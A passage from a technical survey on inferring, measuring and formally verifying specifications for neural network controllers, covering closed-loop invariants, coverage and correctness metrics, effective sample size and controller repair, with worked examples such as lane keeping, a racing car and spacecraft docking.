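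The high shares for the wide range are less useful than they look. The wide range allows cart speeds of up to 100 in either direction, compared with 1 for the narrow range, and has 401,280 times the volume. A tool could therefore find 80% of the exact precondition in the wide range without proving anything about the narrow one. The share weights all inputs equally, whereas support counts the states that a system visited. If a controller spends nearly all its time in the narrow range, the lower figures are the relevant ones.

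PreBoxes also needs a network with few inputs. Its first grid for ACAS Xu divides each of the five inputs into five parts, which gives 3,125 boxes. The same division of Aurora's 30 inputs would give about 9 × 10²⁰. Liu and colleagues name scalability as a limitation, although merging boxes avoids many verifier calls.

#### Activation patterns

A precondition can also refer to the neurons inside the network. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) did this for networks that recognise handwritten digits. A neuron is active for an input if its value is positive. For each digit, they recorded which neurons were active, or inactive, for at least 99% of the training images of that digit. The precondition is that an input produces this pattern, and the postcondition is that the network outputs that digit. Using Marabou, they proved that every input with the pattern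 for 1 gets the label 1, and 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%) have the pattern. Small boxes around the training images cover none of the test images. When they kept only the neurons that were in the same state for all training images of a 1, the pattern covered 99% of the test images of a 1, but Marabou found inputs with the pattern and a different label. A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), looks for patterns with as few neurons as possible, since removing neurons from a pattern makes it cover more inputs.

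### Why a true description can't show a fault

If someone accidentally swapped the two outputs of the CartPole network, it would push left whenever it should push right, and the pole would fall over. PreBoxes would still find the same boxes, with the labels "left" and "right" exchanged. Every proof would be valid, and the shares would be just as high.

An engineer can find a fault only with an independent statement of where the postcondition should hold, as with conditions inferred from a network's own logs. Inputs in that region but outside the proven boxes are then worth examining. The network may still satisfy the postcondition on some of them, because the grid may have been too coarse or the verifier too slow to prove it.

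SpecTRA's specifications could supply such a statement. The verifier refuted most of them for Pensieve, but a refutation doesn't show whether the network breaks the specification almost everywhere in the box or only in a small part of it. For example, an engineer could give PreBoxes the postcondition "not 4300 kbps" and limit the inputs to the corresponding box. The proven parts would narrow down where Pensieve disagrees with the older algorithms. But Pensieve has many more inputs than the networks in the PreBoxes experiments, so the engineer would have to hold most of them constant.

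### Proving that the closed loop stays safe

A requirement on the controlled system, such as "the car stays in its lane", is independent of both the network and any older algorithm. One way to prove it for runs of any length is to find an inductive invariant, a set I of states such that

- every possible starting state is in I,
- every state in I is safe, and
- from every state in I, one step of the closed loop leads to another state in I.

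Under these conditions, a system that starts in I never leaves it. The last condition is the hardest to check because it involves both the network and the system it controls. General-purpose solvers can handle the system's equations but not a large network, while neural network verifiers can handle a large network but not the equations.

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split the check in two with a "bridge predicate" B, a condition on the state s and the action a:

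> for all s in I: B(s, N(s)) holds;
>
> for all s and a with B(s, a): every possible next state is in I.

Their bridge has the form

> B = (p₁ and ψ₁) or (p₂ and ψ₂) or … or (pₙ and ψₙ).

The regions p₁ to pₙ together make up I, and ψᵢ is a condition that the network's action provably satisfies throughout pᵢ. Each pair is a specification with precondition pᵢ and postcondition ψᵢ.

Their algorithm starts with all of I as a single region. It uses auto_LiRPA to compute limits on the network's output over that region, which become ψ. The general-purpose solver Z3 then checks whether every state in the region, combined with every action within the limits, leads back into I. If so, the algorithm keeps the region and its ψ as a pair. If not, it cuts the region in half along each dimension and tries again on the pieces.

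#### A car in a lane

In this invented example, the state x is a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, with positive values to the right. Every half second, the network sets a sideways speed a in metres per second, so

> x′ = x + 0.5a.

The car starts within 0.2 m of the centre and is safe within 1.2 m. The candidate for I is the range from −1 to 1.

| Region p (m) | Proven limits ψ on the speed (m/s) | Possible next positions (m) | Result |
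|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1.2 to 1.2 | −1.6 to 1.6 | split |
| −1 to 0 | −0.1 to 1.2 | −1.05 to 0.6 | split |
| 0 to 1 | −1.2 to 0.1 | −0.6 to 1.05 | split |
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.3 to 1.2 | −0.85 to 0.1 | keep |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.1 to 0.7 | −0.55 to 0.35 | keep |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.7 to 0.1 | −0.35 to 0.55 | keep |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1.2 to −0.3 | −0.1 to 0.85 | keep |

The four pairs marked "keep" form the bridge, and they prove that the car stays within 1 m of the centre forever.

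Limits on the action alone would not have been enough, because the limits for the whole range allow the car to move right at 1.2 m/s, which would be dangerous at the right-hand edge. The network moves the car this way only on the left, but the solver can't use that fact until the regions are separate.

The algorithm can also refute a candidate. Suppose the proven limits between 0.9 and 1 m were 0.3 to 0.35 m/s to the right. Every possible next position would then lie between 1.05 and 1.175 m, outside I, so the range from −1 to 1 would not be an invariant. This would not prove that an accident will happen, because the car would still be within the safe limit of 1.2 m after that step and might never reach 0.9 m.

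#### Results on a two-dimensional maze

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on networks that steer an object through a plane towards a target. The object moves by a tenth of the network's output at each step, and the candidate invariant is the rectangle with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95. They compared the bridge with giving the whole problem to Z3 at once:

| Neurons in each of two layers | Z3 alone | With a bridge | Splits |
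|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 12 |
| 56 | 20 min | 0.4 s | 8 |
| 64 | over 1 h | 0.8 s | 15 |
| 128 | over 1 h | 2.2 s (refuted) | 64 |
| 1,024 | over 1 h | 1.9 s | 38 |

In another version, random noise shortened each movement by up to half. Across both versions, the method proved the invariant for 17 of 18 networks and refuted it for one, taking at most about five seconds each. Each split replaces one region with four, so the 8 to 102 splits in the successful runs correspond to 25 to 307 specifications.

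For the network whose candidate invariant failed, two other tools, which compute all the states a system can reach within a limited time, still proved that the object stays safe for 50 steps. The candidate's failure therefore did not mean that the system was unsafe over those steps. Each tool failed on two of the other networks because its approximations had grown too loose.

The proofs cover safety but not success, and an object that never moved would also satisfy the invariant. The maze has only two state variables, and the network receives both directly. People also have to supply the candidate invariant, and Zhou and Tripakis leave generating it automatically to future work. Their specifications follow from the candidate and the network, so a poor candidate can make the search fail even if the controller is safe.

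### One manoeuvre at a time

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, inferred the regions as well. They simulated a small racing car that steers using laser measurements of its distance to the walls. A track can be any sequence of five kinds of segment: straights, and left and right turns of 90 or 120 degrees.

Their pre- and postconditions apply to the car's position, heading and speed at the start and end of a segment, rather than to a network's inputs and outputs. Two things need proof:

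- A car that enters a segment within its precondition reaches the postcondition without touching a wall.
- The postcondition of each segment implies the precondition of whichever segment comes next.

Together they cover every track built from these segments, including untested tracks. The argument is the same as Hoare's for consecutive parts of a program, where the condition at the end of one part must guarantee the condition at the start of the next.

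#### How they found the regions

The regions are boxes, and the method infers them from simulated trajectories. Suppose the boxes for the start and end of a turn both initially span 0.78 to 0.80 m from the left wall. If a run from 0.78 m ends the turn at 0.76 m, the end box has to grow to include 0.76 m. The next segment can then begin at 0.76 m, so the start box has to grow too. A run from 0.76 m might end at 0.77 m, which is already inside the end box. The boxes grow until they are consistent with every simulated run, and the search fails if a box has to include a state from which the car hits a wall.

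Unlike SpecTRA, this procedure can start new runs wherever a box needs testing. Simulated runs can still miss a dangerous state between two tested ones, so Ivanov and colleagues treated the boxes as candidates. They enlarged each box slightly to allow for approximation errors and passed it to Verisig, a verifier for closed-loop systems.

The resulting precondition is narrow. On a track 1.5 m wide, the car must enter each segment between 0.75 and 0.83 m from the left wall, at 2.4 m/s, with its heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. A narrow precondition is easier to verify, and it is enough here because the controller brings the car back within such narrow ranges at the end of every segment.

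#### What they proved

They proved that the simulated car completes any sequence of the five segments without hitting a wall. The car uses one network for 90-degree turns and straights and another for 120-degree turns, with mirrored inputs for left turns. Other networks predict which kind of segment the car is in. These predictions are sometimes wrong, for example when a corner is still out of the laser's range, so the proof covers all these networks together and doesn't assume the predictions are correct.

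For each of the four kinds of turn, they divided the precondition into 1,000 pieces, and each piece took 5.8 to 12.2 hours on average, depending on the turn. The total was about 36,500 hours, or 19 days on their 80-core machine if each piece used one core. The networks accounted for only about 5% of that time. Most of the pieces were needed because the controller acts only ten times a second, so the car can travel almost a quarter of a metre into a new segment before the controller responds. Without this delay, 20 pieces per kind of turn were enough, at two to three hours each.

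Straights needed a different argument because they can be any length. A small box that the car never leaves is hard to find, because the car may drift slightly out and return a few steps later. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the car keeps returning to the box and stays within a larger safe region between returns.

The guarantee applies to their model of the car, which has constant throttle and 21 laser rays instead of the real sensor's 1,081. They also trained the controllers with verification in mind. The reward encouraged the car to finish turns in the middle of the track, and they changed the reward and repeated the procedure three or four times until the proof succeeded. An engineer verifying an existing controller can't do this. But training for separate manoeuvres had another benefit, because none of the single networks they trained on a whole track completed a lap.

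### Conditions that the surrounding system needs

In the lane example, the half of the proof done with Z3 doesn't depend on the network. If the car is between 0.5 and 1 m to the right of the centre, any sideways speed from −3 to 0 m/s keeps it within the invariant. An engineer can work out this requirement for every controller of this car before training a network. The requirement is stricter than necessary, because a controller that drifts right at 0.1 m/s from 0.6 m violates it even though the car only reaches 0.65 m. Smaller regions reduce this problem.

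*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues at NASA, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing, 2023) derives such requirements for an aircraft that taxis by camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line, with its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

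They modelled only the controller and the aircraft's motion, without the network, and divided distance and heading into ranges. An algorithm then traced every path backwards from the unsafe states and blocked the estimates that lead to them. This produces the "weakest assumption", which allows exactly the sequences of estimates that keep the model safe. With three ranges for distance, the model has 99 states and the assumption for estimates alone has 7. With 101 ranges, the model has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the computation took 82 seconds.

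They extracted specifications for single decisions from a version that also includes the aircraft's true state. One applies when the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 m to one side of the line and its heading is off by 11.7 to 35 degrees towards that side. The network may then estimate both distance and heading correctly, get the heading right but place the aircraft near the line, or get the distance right but estimate a nearly straight heading. In the controller they print, all three estimates produce a left turn, so the errors are harmless.

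Unlike SpecTRA's specifications, the taxiing specification forbids an estimate only if it can lead the aircraft model into an unsafe state. It is based on the safety limits and that model, so it would be wrong if the model were wrong.

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies these conditions, because the network is complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They suggest testing the network on images with known positions, or monitoring its estimates during operation. Such a monitor is strict because it has no access to the aircraft's true position. In their calculations, the chance that the estimates violate the assumption at some point approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

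Astorga and colleagues developed perception contracts in 2023. A contract limits how far the estimated state may be from the true state, so that the controller still keeps the system inside an invariant.

These methods need a requirement that the controller can meet in every situation the model allows. Pensieve cannot guarantee that playback never stops, because a connection can fail completely, which stops playback at any bitrate. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that the weakest assumption can be empty when no behaviour of the network can guarantee safety. An engineer could assume a minimum connection speed instead, but would probably have to take that number from logs.

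## How correctness and coverage are measured across the cases

Scores for inferred specifications are hard to compare, because researchers took their postconditions from different sources and counted different things.

| System | Source of the postcondition | What the method uses | Form of the precondition | Test of correctness | Measure of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecTRA (bitrates, sending rates) | Choices of two older algorithms | Logs only | Overlapping boxes | Confidence on other traces | Share of interesting cells; share of logged steps |
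| AutoSpec (throughput) | Recorded outcomes | Labelled data | Boxes from a tree, without overlap | Precision on test data | Recall |
| SEVIN (steering) | Steering values | Images, steering values | Polytopes in eight learned dimensions | None for the specifications themselves | None reported |
| PreBoxes | The user | The network | Boxes | Proof | Share of the exact precondition's volume |
| Zhou and Tripakis's maze | Proven limits on the network's output | Network, equations of motion, candidate invariant | Boxes | Proof | The whole invariant |
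| Ivanov and colleagues' racing car | Simulated runs | Network, simulator, model of the car | Boxes for the start of a track segment | Proof | Every track built from five kinds of segment |

Confidence and precision measure how well a specification matches its source on new data, while a verifier checks whether Pensieve complies with SpecTRA's specifications. For the last three systems, the test of correctness is a proof, because only proven conditions enter the result.

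### Different meanings of coverage

We can extend the eight-step log from the first section to see how far the coverage measures diverge. Suppose an older algorithm produced the log and the run continues for another 32 steps on a fast connection. At each new step, the buffer holds between 20 and 24 seconds and the algorithm chooses 4300 kbps. The log now has 40 steps, 33 of them at 4300 kbps.

Divide the full range of 4 to 60 seconds into 14 cells of four seconds each. Five cells contain logged steps. All five are interesting in SpecTRA's sense, because none contains all six bitrates. To compute recall, treat the logged bitrate as the right answer. Here are four specification sets, each with a single box:

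| Set | Buffer level (s) | Allowed bitrates (kbps) | Interesting cells | Logged steps | Input volume | Recall | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 20 | all except 4300 | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.29 | 0.175 | 1 |
| B | 20 to 24 | 4300 | 0.2 | 0.825 | 0.07 | 0.825 | 1 |
| C | 4 to 60 | 1200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.025 |
| D | 4 to 60 | all six | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Set A covers most of the interesting cells but few of the steps, and set B does the reverse. An operator monitoring ordinary viewing would prefer B, while an engineer worried about interruptions would prefer A because interruptions happen when the buffer is low.

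Set C requires 1200 kbps everywhere, which is correct at one step in forty. Its recall is still 1 because Jin and colleagues count a point as a miss only if it lies outside every box.

The share of input volume doesn't depend on a log. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2024) measure the proportion of inputs for which a property holds, and Liu and colleagues use the same kind of measure for PreBoxes. As with CartPole, the result depends on the range the engineer starts from. If the buffer had a maximum of 24 seconds instead of 60, set A would cover 80% of the volume instead of 29%.

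SpecTRA's share of interesting cells also depends on how many logged steps a cell needs to count. Requiring at least two would exclude two of the five cells and raise set B's coverage from 0.2 to 0.33 without any change to the specification.

Partial coverage is not enough to establish an invariant. In the lane-keeping example of the previous section, four regions made up the range from −1 to 1 m. Without the region from 0.5 to 1 m, the specifications would still cover 75% of the range, but the car could drift into the gap, where no specification limits its steering.

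### Postconditions that rule out too little

Set D has perfect scores throughout but rules nothing out. Chaudhary and colleagues' cap on outputs and Jin and colleagues' limit on range width both exclude such sets. The width limit also reveals the gap, because discarding specifications lowers recall.

Both remedies measure the size of the postcondition, which can be a poor guide to how much it forbids. The specification for Aurora allows two of three outputs, but the third, exactly zero, hardly ever occurs. A width limit has a similar weakness if the outcomes are unevenly spread. If throughput normally lies between 0 and 50 Mbps but one faulty measurement reads 1,000, a limit of 20% of the full range permits a postcondition 200 Mbps wide, which is wide enough to include every normal measurement.

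A better check is to ask how often the postcondition would hold if we ignored the precondition. In data mining, this comparison is called lift:

> lift = confidence ÷ share of all logged steps whose output the postcondition allows

Set A has a lift of 1 ÷ 0.175, or about 5.7, because bitrates other than 4300 are much more common inside its box than in the log as a whole. Set B has a lift of 1.2. Sets C and D have a lift of exactly 1, so their boxes add no information. The Aurora specification's box adds almost none, because it contains at least 96% of the steps of every Aurora network.

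Lift isn't suitable for every specification. A rule that should hold everywhere, such as never rolling a steel slab below its target thickness, also has a lift of 1 and may be the most important one in the set. For such rules, an engineer could instead check whether a deliberately bad controller breaks them.

### Planted faults and expert review

An engineer could test a whole set of specifications the same way, by taking a controller that behaves well and altering it to choose 4300 kbps whenever the buffer is below 6 seconds. The engineer would then count how many of the bad decisions the specifications flag and how many good ones they flag by mistake. Neither Chaudhary and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report a test of this kind or a review of their specifications by independent experts, and both groups judge their counterexamples themselves.

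Pensieve is known to avoid 1200 and 2850 kbps, and such a test could use this as a real fault. SpecTRA's thirty specifications could not have revealed it, because a network can satisfy them all without ever choosing either bitrate.

Researchers can test preconditions for ordinary programs more directly. *Program Structure Aware Precondition Generation* (2023) compares three tools on 39 methods from a C# project. A precondition is safe if it excludes every input that makes the method fail, and maximal if it excludes no others. Daikon, which infers conditions from program runs, produced 25 safe preconditions and 10 maximal ones, but only 6 that were both. Proviso, an earlier tool, got 34 right, and the paper's new tool got 32. The study also evaluates whether people can easily reason about the results.

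Measuring the two kinds of error separately is useful because a set of conditions can be too strict in some places and too loose in others. The test is harder to apply to a bitrate controller, which doesn't raise an error when it makes a poor choice. Someone has to decide which choices were poor, and one way to know in advance is to plant the faults.

### How much evidence a log contains

All the scores based on data also depend on how many independent observations they use. If a connection is bad for a minute, every decision in that minute has similar inputs, and a specification that fails once will probably fail several times in a row. So 50,000 steps from 100 runs provide less evidence than 50,000 independent draws.

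Suppose each run has m steps. Give each step a score of 1 if it violates the specification and 0 if it doesn't, and let ρ be the average correlation between the scores of two steps from the same run. The variance of a run's average score is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent steps. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent steps that would give an equally precise estimate, is

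> n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n = 50,000 and m = 500. Suppose every step has support and the measured confidence is 96%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ n_eff):

| Correlation within a run (ρ) | Effective sample size | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 8,347 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 982 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.8 |

Even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size, because each step has 499 others in its run. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9 and the correlation falls by 10% with each further step between them, ρ is about 0.035 and the effective sample size is about 2,700.

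Jin and colleagues compute their certificate with Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent points. With 50,000 points, the margin was 0.547 percentage points. We can correct the calculation by treating each run as a single observation. A run's share of violations lies between 0 and 1, so if the runs are independent and equally long, the inequality holds with N = 100 runs. The margin becomes √(2.996 ÷ 200) = 0.122, or about 12 percentage points. This margin is conservative, but it holds however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other.

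#### Splitting by run

Correlation also affects how to divide the data. If steps from one run end up in both the training and the test set, the test partly measures how well the specifications fit a run they were inferred from. Chaudhary and colleagues avoid this by using separate network traces for inference and testing. Jin and colleagues don't say whether they kept whole recordings together.

This matters for throughput, where neighbouring data points can share four of their five measurements. Since 60% of the data went into generation, a random split would have given each of a test point's two neighbours a 60% chance of being in the generation data, so about 84% of test points would have had at least one near-copy there. These near-copies would also raise the grid and k-means scores, though probably less than those of a tree with up to 30 levels, which can fit individual points more closely.

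### When a new controller replaces the old one

Splitting the log by run still tests the specifications only on the controllers that produced it. A new controller steers the system into different states, as SpecTRA's low support on Pensieve showed.

Scores for correctness can also change, even if the new controller stays inside the boxes. Suppose a box has two halves. The specification matches what the older algorithm would do in 99% of states in the left half and in 60% of states in the right half. If the older algorithm spends 90% of its time in the left half, its log gives a confidence of

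> 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.951.

If the new controller spends only 20% of its time there, the figure for the states it visits is

> 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.678.

The specification is unchanged, but it now forbids the older algorithm's choice in about a third of the states that matter. In a closed loop, replacing the controller changes the data, so such a shift isn't just due to chance in the dataset.

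An engineer can partly correct for this by giving more weight to old steps in regions that the new controller visits often. This doesn't help where the log has no steps, so someone has to run the older algorithm on the states the new controller reaches there and record its decisions. SpecTRA doesn't do this, although Chaudhary and colleagues could have collected these decisions for video streaming in the simulator they already used. If engineers retrain the network to satisfy the new specifications, it will visit different states, and they will have to repeat the comparison.

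### A run can fail although every step complies

Suppose that all the specifications are right, and that the controller satisfies every one of them at every step. The run can still end badly. In this invented example, a careful driver's log gives two specifications for a car approaching an obstacle:

- If the obstacle is less than 20 m away, brake at 4 m/s².
- If it is 20 to 100 m away, the acceleration must be between −4 and 2 m/s².

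The driver always reached the 20 m mark at 12 m/s or less. From 12 m/s, the car needs 12² ÷ (2 × 4) = 18 m to stop, so the driver never hit anything.

Now a neural controller is 48 m from the obstacle, also at 12 m/s, and accelerates at 2 m/s² for the next 28 m. It reaches the 20 m mark at 16 m/s and brakes as required, but it needs 32 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at almost 10 m/s. The harmful decision was to accelerate. The specification allowed this because the driver had sometimes accelerated at that distance when the car was slow.

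Including speed in the preconditions would help, but the engineer would also need to know which combinations of speed and distance make an accident unavoidable under any sequence of actions. For this car, they are the states in which speed² is more than 8 times the distance. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) calls such states the losing set. Blocking only actions whose next state is an accident comes too late for a car already in the losing set.

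*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) likewise calls it inadequate to check a network in isolation when the requirement concerns the whole system. It distinguishes two ways of checking the whole system, reachability analysis and falsification. Reachability analysis computes every state the system could enter. It can prove safety but needs the system's equations. Falsification simulates many runs in search of one that fails. It doesn't need the equations but cannot prove that no failure exists. The paper's own method starts with one simulated environment and changes it a little at a time, re-simulating only the affected part of the run, until the controller fails.

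### What closed-loop verifiers can check

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports some of the most recent improvements in reachability tools. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, treats a run as one long computation that alternates between copies of the network and the system's equations of motion. It encloses the curved parts of those equations between flat upper and lower bounds, so it can carry bounds through the whole run as other verifiers do through a single network. If the resulting bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem into cases. It can split on a neuron or on the range of a state variable, at any step of the run. In two tests, splitting this way made the computed final set of states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than using the same number of splits on the starting states alone.

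They tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. In each, the system has to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. For four of the problems the requirement turned out not to hold. The table shows the other eight, with the time each tool took to prove the requirement:

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 10.0 s |
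| Oscillator (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 6.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | no result |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no result | 20.0 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | no result |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | no result |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no result | no result | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no result | no result | no result |

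CLIPPER proved six of the eight true requirements. Akinwande and colleagues say it "solves" 10 of the 12 problems, but that count includes the four false requirements, for which it only computed the set of reachable states.

CORA is faster on the three problems in which the vehicle turns. CLIPPER encloses each set of states in a box, which fits badly when the set rotates and so includes extra states at every step. CORA uses more flexible shapes. Boxes have the same drawback as preconditions for a single decision, but it gets worse over a whole run.

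These proofs cover a fixed number of discrete time steps, so they don't directly cover the continuous motion between steps. People wrote all the requirements. No problem in the set resembles video streaming, where the next state depends on a network connection that nobody can describe with equations.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Kresse and colleagues use a failed proof to correct the controller. Their method, ReachECO, works with controllers that divide the state space into boxes and assign one fixed action to each. Such a controller is effectively a long list of specifications, each allowing one output, and a repair changes the output for some boxes.

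1. Compute the states that the system can reach, one step at a time.
2. If some of these states could lead to an unsafe one, look for other actions that avoid it.
3. If no such action exists, go back one step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on.
4. Combine the corrections so that each box has exactly one action, staying close to the original controller.
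5. Recompute the reachable states from the earliest step that the changes affect.

If the set of reachable states stops growing, it forms an inductive invariant and the controller is safe for any number of steps. Otherwise the proof covers only the number of steps checked. The method can also end without an answer.

ReachECO repaired all five adaptive cruise controllers that Kresse and colleagues trained, and proved them safe indefinitely. This took an average of 19 seconds when ReachECO started with only the set of collision states and could correct the controller only with full braking, and 2 seconds when it started with the losing set. The controllers' average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues retrained ordinary networks with a reward for safety, but none was safe in every test run.

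In spacecraft docking, three controllers were proved safe until docking, for a larger starting region than the competition's. One had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs before ReachECO changed 3,309 of its boxes, less than 0.001% of the total. Another needed no changes. CLIPPER failed on a docking problem, but the comparison isn't fair, because it had to deal with an ordinary network, which is much harder to analyse than a controller with one action per box.

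In the third task, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs. If the runs were independent, this would still allow an accident rate of up to about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO then made 1,358 searches one step ahead, 88 two steps ahead and 7 three steps ahead. After 42 seconds it had changed 39 boxes, and the controller passed.

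The simulated runs had almost never entered some of the regions that ReachECO changed. Kresse and colleagues suggest that either the simulations missed some rare accidents or the bounds on the car's motion were loose enough to include collisions that can't happen.
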